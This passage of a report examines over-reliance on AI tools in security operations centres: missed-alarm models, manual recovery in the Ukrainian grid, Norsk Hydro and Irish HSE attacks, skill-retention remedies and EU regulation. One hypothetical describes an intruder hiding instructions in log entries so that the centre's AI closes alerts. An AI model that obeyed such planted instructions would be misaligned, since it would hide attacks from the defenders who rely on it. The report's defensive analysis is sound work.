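People can also dismiss correct alarms. The missed-attack formula leaves this out, because every attack the tool flags counts as stopped. In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts dismissed 12% of the malicious emails it had flagged.

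*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models the effect of such mistakes. Its system flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts reviewing flagged alerts confirm 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, and the system acts automatically on flagged alerts that nobody reviews. As the share of alerts reviewed rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

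In the model, 2% of events are attacks, so among 10,000 events, full review would prevent about 1,166 unnecessary interventions, such as disconnecting a harmless laptop, but would let through 17 more attacks. Full review would be worthwhile unless a missed attack cost more than about 68 times as much as an unnecessary intervention. The theft of a payroll database could easily cost more than 68 times as much as a clerk losing a morning's work.

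This result follows largely from the model's design, in which analysts see only what the system has flagged. They can reject a true alarm but cannot find an attack the system missed. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that automatic responses always work. But its assumption that analysts dismiss 10% of true alarms is close to the 12% in the Microsoft trial.

The missed-attack formula can include these dismissals:

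attacks missed = (tool's catch rate × share of true alarms that people dismiss) + (1 − tool's catch rate) × (1 − human's catch rate on what the tool clears)

The table applies it to analysts who rely on the AI, using the trial's error rates. Where people don't review the alarms, the assumption is that the system acts on all of them successfully.

| What people review | Missed if the tool catches 95% | Missed if the tool catches 20% |
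|---|---|---|
| Only what the tool flags | 16.4% | 82.4% |
| Only what the tool clears | 2.3% | 36.8% |
| Everything | 13.7% | 39.2% |

With a good tool, people who review everything miss far more attacks by dismissing true alarms (11.4%) than by trusting false negatives (2.3%). Reviewing only the items the tool clears misses the fewest attacks in both conditions, but the organisation then has to deal with every false alarm. This also takes the most work per attack found, because nearly everything a good tool clears is harmless. Reviewing only the alarms takes much less work, which is why Microsoft's product works that way, but nobody will notice a novel attack that the tool has cleared.

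Skill loss could make it harder over time to choose how much analysts should review. In the model, if analysts confirmed only 70% of true alarms, 69% of attacks would be caught with full review and 98% with none. Aljumaily and colleagues note that the best amount of human review in their model therefore falls as analysts become less accurate, and suggest that this could create a feedback loop. A manager who followed the model would give analysts fewer alerts to judge, which could make them even less accurate and weaken the case for involving them. The model keeps the analysts' accuracy fixed, so it can't show how far this would go.

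## Working without the tool during an attack

An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict from an AI tool may never learn of the mistake, but the loss of the tool itself is obvious. Suppose the centre in the payroll case discovers that an intruder has been hiding instructions in log entries to make its AI close alerts. The managers switch the AI off until its maker can repair it. The analysts can no longer over-rely on its verdicts, but the centre's defence now depends on whether they can still do the work without it.

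In the best-documented cases of people working by hand during a cyberattack, they had lost ordinary computing, not AI. The attacks hit Ukraine's power distributors in 2015, the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019 and the Irish health service in 2021.

### Closing the breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distributor saw the cursors on their screens start moving by themselves. Intruders were using the company's own control software to open circuit breakers and cut off the supply. They also changed passwords so that staff couldn't log back in, according to E&E News. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reports that the attacks affected more than 50 substations at three regional companies and left about 225,000 customers without power.

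The attackers had prepared to slow the recovery as well. They overwrote the software in the devices that passed commands from the control room to the substations, so repairing the operators' computers would not have restored remote control. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) calls this "blowing the bridges". The attackers also wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with fake calls.

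Field crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Every customer had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. The companies were still running the substations manually more than two months later. None of these accounts gives the attack's financial cost. SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack's effect on the national power system as low, though probably high or critical for the companies.

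The crews could do this partly because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. A US official said in a blog interview, quoted by E&E News, that the crews also "knew where to go". SANS warns that utilities with more automation may be unable to restore large parts of their networks this way. It is also easier to send crews around one small region than across several American states.

A power grid also has an advantage over a security centre, because it keeps supplying electricity after its control computers fail unless something opens a breaker. The power therefore stayed on once the crews had closed the breakers. In a security centre, new alerts keep arriving whether or not anyone can deal with them.

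### An aluminium company and a health service

On 19 March 2019, an attack encrypted computers at the Norwegian multinational Norsk Hydro. The company switched to manual operations "as far as possible", Meyer (2019) reported that day in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’*. Four of its five business areas kept production close to normal by using labour-intensive workarounds, according to Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro*. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, had the worst disruption and the largest losses.

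Two days after the attack, Norsk Hydro was still restoring its systems with help from Microsoft and other firms (Norsk Hydro, 2019). Staff eventually checked every computer in the company and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. The company first estimated the cost for the year at 650 to 750 million Norwegian kroner, and later put the total at about 800 million. Its summary of the attack doesn't include a date for full recovery or a reason why Extruded Solutions did so much worse. That division's staff may have been less able to work by hand, but the division may also have lost more computers or depended on them more.

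Of the three cases, the Irish one most resembles a decision to withdraw a tool that nobody can trust. On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted part of the computer systems of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. The HSE shut down its whole network, including systems the attackers had not touched, to stop the damage from spreading.

Staff turned to pen and paper, mobile phones and fax machines, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review for the HSE's board. The Comptroller and Auditor General, the state auditor, describes the effect on patients in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). Five radiotherapy centres stopped treatment, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to take urgent cases. Hospitals could still take X-rays but couldn't look up old ones or send new ones elsewhere. Keeping records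 on paper took longer, and staff may have left things out because no computer prompted them. Staff later had to enter the paper records into the restored systems, and some data was lost for good.

After a month, about half of the HSE's applications were working again. Restoring 99% of them took 130 days, even though the attackers had released a decryption key within a week. PwC thought it highly likely that recovery would have taken much longer without the key.

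The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021. This excludes costs at hospitals run by voluntary organisations. Nobody calculated the cost of the extra staff time, which would have been the best measure of what working by hand cost. HSE (2024) gives a total of €102.1 million, including legal costs, but HSE (2025) describes the same sum as investment in cybersecurity since the attack, so the total seems to combine the cost of the damage with spending on improvements. The HSE initially estimated that further security improvements would cost almost €657 million over seven years.

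PwC judged that the services best able to keep going were arguably those that still relied on paper records. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* describes radiotherapy departments as particularly vulnerable because they depend on technology and have often gone paperless. Staff can't deliver a dose of radiation by hand, however skilled they are. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, reports that a French hospital cancelled operations because it had lost its digital sterilisation records and couldn't verify that its instruments were sterile.

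Skill may have mattered more before the shutdown. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin warned the HSE of malicious activity two days before the encryption, and the HSE's antivirus provider emailed its security team the following day, but the HSE did not open an investigation. Beaumont and the Department of Health acted on warnings about their own networks and prevented widespread encryption.

The HSE had about 15 cybersecurity staff for more than 70,000 devices, and PwC found that they lacked the expertise and experience their work required. The contrast with Beaumont and the department gives some support to the premise that competent people can limit the damage, but those two also had better monitoring. Nothing suggests that the HSE's staff had lost their skill by relying on a tool.

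### How far the cases apply to AI

The attackers took away remote controls, records and email, but staff could still use their own judgement because the computers had not been supplying it. Irish doctors who couldn't retrieve an old scan could still interpret a new one, and the Ukrainian crews knew that an open breaker needed closing. A security team that loses its AI, by contrast, might still have working email, logs and search tools, but its analysts might no longer know what to search for.

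The cases are good evidence that manual work can limit the damage from an attack, and that it can be slow and expensive. They are weak evidence about skill atrophy, because nobody measured how well these workers could do their jobs by hand before the attacks, or compared them with similar workers who had practised more or less.

### Navigation without satellites

Satellite navigation can stop working or give a wrong position. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, and the receiver usually shows that it has lost its position. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the receiver may keep showing a plausible but wrong position.

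The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, when GPS had made the skill seem unnecessary. It later brought the training back, and the US Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. A navigator with a sextant can usually fix a ship's position only to within a mile or two. That is far less precise than GPS, but it is good enough to cross an ocean and doesn't rely on a signal that an attacker could jam.

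Pilots need help from others as well as skill. In 2023, crews flying over the Middle East reported that spoofing had also corrupted their inertial navigation systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's own movements and should have served as a backup. Some had to ask air traffic controllers which way to steer. That worked because controllers had radar and the crews had realised their instruments were wrong.

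In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because of GPS interference, and the airline suspended the route for about a month. The problem was that the approaches it used at Tartu depended on GPS, not that its pilots had lost their skills, and Finnair waited until the airport had an alternative.

### Controls, maps and staff

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that human staff make an organisation more resilient. Attackers often fool people but can't control them directly, as they can software. An organisation that replaces staff with AI loses this protection, and the remaining staff may lose the skill to take over from it.

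People who still have the skill may lack the controls or tools to use it. Lohn's examples are self-driving cars without steering wheels, industrial control systems without consoles, and shops that no longer sell maps or sextants. Removing the controls can also make the loss of skill permanent. Once few people can use a console, a manufacturer has good reason to leave it out of the next model, and then nobody can learn on it. *A resilient workforce*, a study of the Irish attack, likewise treats resilience as depending on what helps teams and organisations adapt rather than on how well individuals cope.

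Ukraine's manual controls had survived from an earlier era. After the attack, some American specialists argued for adding simple manual backups to the most important parts of the US grid. E&E News also quotes Cris Thomas, a security strategist, who called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward" and recommended better patches and secure coding. These measures would prevent some attacks but wouldn't have helped the Ukrainian operators once they had lost control of their screens.

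Lohn calls the paper's assessments preliminary and does not measure how often AI has led organisations to remove manual controls. Lohn also gives a reason to accept some dependence on AI. Small organisations have no team of skilled analysts to lose and can't afford security staff around the clock, so a reliable AI could give them protection they never had.

### A week without the AI

A security team would rarely want to switch off an AI tool just because it missed a new kind of attack, since it would still catch the old ones. Switching it off makes more sense if an attacker can control it. The team would also have to work without the tool if its maker shut it down.

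Suppose a centre receives 2,000 alerts a day, or 14,000 a week, and has to work without its AI for seven days. Each of its 12 analysts can spend 30 hours that week on alerts, and investigating one by hand takes 15 minutes on average. In those 360 hours, the team can investigate 1,440 alerts, about 10% of the total. Investigating all 14,000 would take 3,500 hours, or 117 analysts.

A common objection to keeping a human fallback is that no team, however skilled, could cope with present alert volumes. These invented but plausible figures support that objection if coping means investigating every alert, because analysts who worked twice as fast would still reach only 21% of them.

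But the team's aim is to find attacks, and it can choose which alerts to investigate. Suppose 20 of the 14,000 alerts come from real attacks. The centre's written list of what to investigate first, such as unusual connections from payroll machines, places 12 of the 20 attacks among the first 720 alerts and 15 among the first 1,440. Practised analysts recognise 83% of the attacks they investigate, the same rate as the control group in the Microsoft trial. Rusty analysts take twice as long over each alert and recognise 60%.

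| Analysts | Alerts investigated | Attacks found without the list | Attacks found with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 1,440 | 1.7 | 12.5 |
| Rusty | 720 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

Practised analysts with a list of important machines find more than half of the attacks while checking only 10% of the alerts. In this example the list matters more than the analysts' skill, but it takes skilled people to write a good one. The list would help less against a novel attack on a machine that nobody thought was important.

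The analysts also need access to the raw records. If they have been reading the AI's summaries, they may not have accounts on the systems that hold the logs, or a way to search the logs without the AI. The logs may also be too long for people to read. Lohn notes that defenders already throw away potentially useful data because people can't handle it all, whereas AI can examine far more. A centre that collects records for an AI to read would need a smaller selection ready for people.

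The centre should also keep the records of the 12,560 alerts that nobody investigates, so that the repaired AI can check them the following week. Finding an intruder a week late can still be worthwhile, because attackers spent eight weeks inside the HSE's network before they encrypted anything, and more than six months inside the Ukrainian companies. The objection about volume is much stronger for attacks that finish within minutes. Against those, the centre would have to rely on simpler automatic defences, such as a rule that disconnects any machine that starts encrypting thousands of files.

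Written procedures would save time during an attack. They should state who may disconnect a machine or shut down a service, and how to reach those people if email is not working. The HSE had no ready list of its most important clinical systems, so its response teams could not focus on the most urgent work at first. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert, advises operators to plan for a control system that is actively working against them. For a security centre, this means being able to ignore the AI's verdicts and also revoke its permission to act on the network.

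The centre can also reduce the number of alerts. SANS and E-ISAC suggest that a utility under attack halt changes to its systems and disconnect parts of the network it can do without. If similar measures halved the alerts, the 12 analysts could investigate 21% of the remainder without working any faster. The rest of the organisation would lose services, as Irish patients did. An attacker could also set off thousands of false alerts, much as the fake calls swamped the Ukrainian call centre.

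Finally, the centre could borrow staff. Norsk Hydro and the HSE both relied heavily on outside specialists, and Ireland's Defence Forces also helped the HSE. Twenty extra analysts could investigate another 2,400 alerts in the week. But Lohn warns that a weakness in a widely used AI defender could expose many organisations at once. If they all had to switch it off in the same week, they would compete for the same outside analysts.

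## Which skills to keep and how to keep them

Keeping analysts ready to work without AI means paying them to practise something the AI usually does better, and there is a good case against doing so. Societies often stop maintaining skills they no longer need. Few accountants can still add a long column of figures in their heads, and few drivers could start a car with a crank. Analysts could also spend the practice hours repairing known flaws, which would probably stop more attacks.

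In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out a philosophical version of this case before arguing against it. The argument is that if an AI is right more often than a person, the person does best to adopt its verdicts outright, because mixing in a less accurate opinion tends to lower accuracy. Suppose an AI judges 99% of alerts correctly and an analyst 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 16% of alerts, and an analyst who overruled the AI each time would be wrong in about 95% of those cases.

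Letting a skill go is fairly safe when the tool that replaces it rarely fails, people notice when it does, and they can easily get another. A calculator meets all these conditions, and nobody profits from making it add wrongly. A security tool that faces a novel attack may meet none of them. The US Navy brought back navigation by the stars partly because of possible attackers.

The argument for deference also assumes that the AI's record applies to the case at hand. Lange proposes that people normally defer to a reliable AI, but treat its verdict as strong evidence added to their own reasons. They should hold back from deferring if the case is outside the range where the AI has proved reliable, if the AI shows bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable expert or AI reaches a different verdict, or if they know something the AI probably did not take into account. An analyst who knows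 that the laptop belongs to a payroll clerk might have such a reason not to defer.

Lange expects this habit to limit the loss of expertise because people keep thinking about their cases. That is plausible, but Lange supports it with argument rather than measurements. Recognising that a case lies outside the AI's range also takes expertise, so an analyst whose skill has faded may follow the advice faithfully and still defer to the AI at the wrong moment.

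### How much skill to keep

The most demanding position is that analysts should stay able to do the whole job by hand. The best reason is that nobody knows in advance which part of a tool will fail. Bainbridge's point about memory also supports this position, since people build a working understanding of a system by using it. But much of the practice it requires would go to searches and reports that the AI handles well.

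A less demanding option is to keep only the skill of checking, which concentrates practice on the judgement that decides whether an attack gets through. But people may learn to check by doing the work themselves, as the engineers without AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have done.

Others would back up the first AI with a second one or with simpler automatic defences. Machines work as fast as the attacks do and don't lose skills through disuse. Better design can also cut their misses sharply, as the comparison of AI investigators showed. But two AIs may miss the same attacks, and when they disagree, someone still has to decide which is right.

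A centre could combine these positions by letting most people's search skills fade but keeping written instructions, maintaining judgement in everyone who reviews verdicts, and keeping full manual skill in a smaller group. If 4 of 12 analysts formed that group, the most expensive practice would cost a third as much as training all 12. The group would have to be large enough to cover holidays and resignations, and it would be of little use in an attack that ends before anyone can reach its members.

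Beginners need a different division of tasks. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) sort medical trainees' tasks into four groups. AI may do the first group outright. In the second, it extends what an already competent trainee can do, and in the third, it supports the trainee's own reasoning. Trainees should learn the fourth group from a human expert, either because the task needs human judgement or because they would miss too much learning by handing it to AI. The same task can belong to different groups for different people. For example, a senior analyst might let AI explain an encrypted tunnel's origin, while a trainee works it out with a colleague.

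Tsim and colleagues offer no data on whether this sorting helps. It also requires trainees to know what they can do, and they often don't. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients, and 95% to 98% overestimated their own performance. Supervisors may therefore need to do the sorting.

### When practice pays for itself

A simple rule can help a centre decide whether practice is worth the money. It should practise if:

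yearly cost of practice < attacks per year that pass the tool × loss per attack × gain in the human catch rate

The last figure is how much practice raises the share of those attacks that people catch. Suppose one attack gets past the tool every two years, each costs $2 million, and practice raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points. The limit is then 0.5 × $2,000,000 × 0.2, or $200,000 a year.

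| Attacks per year that pass the tool | Equivalent to one every | Most that practice is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | $20,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | $200,000 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | $2,000,000 |

Doubling any of the three figures doubles the limit, but the number of attacks is by far the hardest to estimate, because nobody has a list of the ones that went unnoticed. A centre can test its analysts' catch rate, which can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. It can estimate losses from what attacks have cost similar organisations.

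Checking a sample of the alerts a tool clears gives only limited assurance that it isn't missing attacks. Suppose the tool clears 2,000 alerts a day, and skilled analysts re-examine 500 of them at random without finding an attack. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate of missed attacks could still be as high as 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. The tool could therefore be missing anywhere from zero to about 4,400 malicious alerts among the 730,000 it clears in a year.

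The rule may be easier to use in reverse, to find how many attacks would justify a given budget. With the same loss and gain as before, practice that costs $57,600 a year pays for itself if at least one attack gets past the tool about every seven years. Managers who don't know how many attacks they miss may still have a view on whether one in seven years is plausible.

The average loss can also mislead, because a few disasters may account for most of it. An attack that costs $50 million, roughly the scale of the HSE's losses in 2021, would justify the same $200,000 a year even if it got past the tool only once in fifty years. But the loss should include only damage that people could have prevented by catching the attack, which may be very little if the attack finishes in minutes.

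The gain from practice depends on how the centre organises its work as well as on skill. If nobody looks at the alerts the tool clears, as in the Microsoft product, practice can't help staff catch the tool's false negatives. Practice could still help them handle the alerts the tool flags, or keep working when the tool is off, but the rule doesn't include either benefit.

### Work without the AI

The most direct remedy is to have analysts investigate some alerts by hand on a regular schedule. In the earlier forgetting-curve example, even imperfect monthly sessions preserved most of the skill.

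No published trial seems to have tested whether regular unaided work preserves security analysts' skills, and the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. Such work may have been enough for the Japanese doctors, but it did not prevent the fall in the Polish doctors' performance. If the Polish doctors' problem was lower attention, more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

In a busy centre, managers will be tempted to cancel the sessions whenever the queue grows. Analysts may also pick easy alerts, such as harmless newsletters, which don't teach them to recognise an intrusion. They might also miss a real attack that the AI would have caught. The centre can reduce that risk by running the AI in the background and showing its verdict once the analyst has finished. Comparing the two verdicts also gives analysts some of the feedback that closed tickets don't.

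Much shorter periods of manual work can improve attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, gave people three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 experiment. Participants had to notice when the computer monitoring the engines failed. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been monitoring the computer poorly took over. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

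All the groups caught few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that could take over caught significantly more after the ten minutes of manual work, when the computer was running the task again. Doing the task by hand may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or that the task needed attention.

The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how well people watched the computer, which is evidence about complacency rather than about keeping a skill for months. Ten minutes in every 90 would take up about 53 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A centre could save time by returning only inattentive analysts to manual work, as the researchers did with one group, but analysts might see this as a punishment and start hiding their mistakes.

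A drill with the AI tool switched off gives people practice and tests the whole centre. It may reveal missing accounts for log systems or confusion over who can authorise a shutdown. Two days of drills a year are too few to maintain judgement on their own, and there seem to be no controlled trials of such drills in security centres. Switching off a live tool also leaves the organisation less protected for the day, unless a separate team watches the AI's alarms.

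Drills can easily make a centre look better prepared than it is. Managers may announce the date, choose a quiet week and put their best analysts on duty. Even a realistic drill won't detect over-reliance, because the AI tool is switched off and analysts can't defer to it.

### Delaying or withholding the verdict

Analysts can also practise judgement while using AI if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They then have to find and weigh the evidence themselves, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. But people who have already decided may ignore good advice, as experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues suggested.

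Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found signs of both effects in a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. They took no longer, but when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. The sample was small, but the last result suggests that a centre should automatically send such disagreements to a second analyst.

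In a larger experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to make choices about food with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Analysts who dislike the extra step may hastily enter "benign" to see the AI's verdict, and the centre would then mistake these entries for independent judgements. Requiring an answer on only a few alerts a day, with a sentence of reasons, might make this less likely.

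The AI could also give a hint instead of an answer. Participants in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment chose whether to ask for hints or answers, so a chess experiment in which the researchers controlled access to help gives better evidence. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish school experiment, ran it with a colleague, who describes it in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*.

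More than 200 chess students trained for 12 weeks on a platform that gave them all AI tips at key moments. A randomly chosen group could also request help whenever they wanted. Those who received only the platform's tips improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who could request more. Requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, although the students making them knew they were relying on the AI too much.

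They also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%, which is less than half of the gap. The researchers found that requests did harm on problems that were difficult but within a student's reach, and made little difference on very easy or very hard ones. More motivated students lost less from having the button, but more skilled students lost no less than beginners.

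The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that tips are better than practising alone. But it suggests that an organisation can't rely on each person's self-control to limit how much help they use. The researchers recommend signals that mark an important decision without giving the solution. For the payroll alert, the tool might prompt the analyst to check whose laptop opened the tunnel.

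Such hints slow the work down, so a centre could use them on only some alerts. They are also weaker against novel attacks, because the AI has to pick out what the analyst should check. If it misses the relevance of the owner's job, it will direct the analyst to something else, such as the server's reputation.

### Planted errors

A centre can also plant errors, such as a simulated attack that the AI appears to have marked harmless. Analysts who know that some verdicts are deliberately wrong have a reason to check, and can learn soon afterwards whether they caught the error. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, experiencing failures during training worked better than a warning.

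Airport security has used this approach for years. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. One reason is that people often miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in images that resembled packed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Wolfe's team later reduced such misses by adding short periods in which targets were common and people received full feedback.

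Most of that improvement came from people being more willing to report a target, so it brought more false alarms. This could still help analysts who see AI verdicts, since most of their extra misses in the Microsoft trial seemed to come from reluctance to raise an alarm. It would be less help to people who no longer know what an attack looks like.

Planted errors don't work as tests if analysts learn to recognise them. If simulated attacks have a telltale server name or arrive every Monday, analysts can catch every test and still approve the AI's real mistakes. The centre also has to remove the tests from its records, or the false verdicts may end up in the AI's training data. Someone must be ready to stop an analyst from disconnecting a working payroll server over a simulated intrusion. Tests based on known attacks also don't show how analysts would handle a method nobody on the team has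 thought of.

### Fitting the remedies to a budget

These costs are for the invented centre with 12 analysts, at $100 an hour. Hints are not included because their cost depends mainly on software changes.

| Remedy | Time required | Hours a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating alerts by hand | Four hours a month per analyst | 576 | $57,600 |
| Deciding before seeing the verdict | Two alerts a day per analyst, with 10 extra minutes each, for 220 days | 880 | $88,000 |
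| Planted errors | One a week per analyst for 48 weeks, with 30 minutes to prepare and investigate each | 288 | $28,800 |
| Drills | Two eight-hour days a year | 192 | $19,200 |

All four would cost $193,600, just below the $200,000 limit if the tool misses one attack every two years. If it missed only one every ten years, the limit would be $40,000, which would pay for planted errors or drills but not both. Planted errors would probably be the better choice, because they also give managers regular information about how well people check the AI.

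The comparison assumes that whichever remedies the centre buys will raise the catch rate by 20 points, but nobody has measured the gain from any of them in a working security centre. A cheaper set might achieve less, which would lower the limit as well as the cost.

### How to measure a decline

Ordinary performance figures are a poor guide to lost skill because they include the AI's work. The cancer clinicians in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* planned treatments 15% faster after their hospital introduced an AI tool, and reported more confidence. But after some months, specialists began to say their intuition was "rusting", and one admitted to approving plans too quickly. The year-long study of 42 professionals relied mostly on interviews, workshops and sessions in which they thought aloud as they worked, so it is good evidence of what they noticed but doesn't measure how much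 skill they lost.

To measure skill loss, a centre should test analysts without AI before it buys the tool and regularly afterwards. Each test needs harmless cases as well as attacks, since an analyst could otherwise score 100% by calling everything malicious. The tests should also be equally difficult. The centre can arrange this by preparing two sets of cases, giving each to half the team, and swapping them in the next test.

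A test with the AI on, including some planted errors, would also measure over-reliance. A centre that already uses AI can no longer get a true baseline, but it can start testing now and watch for any further decline.

Chance makes small declines hard to detect. Suppose analysts catch 83% of attacks before the AI arrives and 70% two years later. The number of attacks that a centre needs in each test period is:

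n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.83, p₂ is 0.70, and p̄ is their average, 0.765. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, the probability of finding an apparent change when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the probability of detecting a decline of this size if it is real. The result is about 166 attacks in each period, plus the harmless cases.

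If each analyst's monthly manual session included two planted attacks, the team of 12 would reach 166 in about seven months. A team of three would need more than two years, and its analysts' skill could change a lot in that time. With only 30 attacks in each period, the small team would have about a one in five chance of detecting the fall from 83% to 70%. It would need about 31 per period to detect a fall to 50% with the usual 80% power, so its analysts might be missing half of all attacks by the time it had clear evidence.

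The formula also assumes that the results are independent. If all 12 analysts face the same 14 attacks, the centre has 168 results, but they cover only 14 attacks, and one unusually hard case could distort the comparison. Small organisations could pool their results from a shared set of test cases through an industry body. They would then learn whether analysts' skills were declining in general, but still not much about their own analysts.

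Even a clear decline might have another cause, such as the departure of the best analysts or a change in the kinds of attack in the test. A company with several sites could introduce the AI at some of them first and compare the results. Without such a comparison, the centre would not know whether AI was responsible, but knowing that its fallback had weakened would be enough to justify more practice.

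### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have done the most to maintain skills. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allowed. Its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path also covers manual flying. Both documents are advisory, but separate rules require US airlines to train pilots in simulators on manoeuvres such as flying manually at low speed or without reliable airspeed readings.

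These measures depend on airlines giving pilots enough suitable practice. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. In the 747 experiment, refresher training on puzzling instrument readings made no visible difference. Requiring training in a skill therefore doesn't ensure that people keep it.

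Cybersecurity agencies have begun to give similar advice for industrial control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with eight partners in the US and six other countries, lists "skill erosion" among the risks of AI. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the feel of a vibrating machine.

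They also advise operators to ensure that any process with AI can revert to older automation or manual control. The guidance calls for staff to maintain their competence alongside AI, but its training advice includes no schedule for practice and no test of unaided performance, so an operator could follow it with a single course.

CISA's CI Fortify programme puts more emphasis on rehearsal. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA asks operators of critical infrastructure to plan for running essential systems in isolation "for weeks to months", and to practise replacing systems or switching to manual operation. In July 2026, CISA (2026) announced further joint guidance on isolating vital systems during a serious attack. The programme mainly concerns industrial equipment, but these rehearsals would give staff some manual practice. A security centre could similarly rehearse working without its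 AI.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable these people "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on AI, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 does not require anyone to practise without the AI or to test whether overseers have kept their skill. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness alone may not prevent automation bias.

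Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by EU product safety laws. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by that update.

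Many security centres may never come under Article 14. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which accompany draft guidelines, count an AI as high-risk if it supports decisions about an electricity grid's stability or shutdown. They exclude an AI that only monitors the grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff. Article 14 would therefore protect the person who runs the grid but not the analyst who defends its network.

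A broader AI literacy duty does cover ordinary security tools, but the 2026 regulation weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. An analyst could meet any reasonable standard of AI literacy and still be unable to investigate an alert without the AI.
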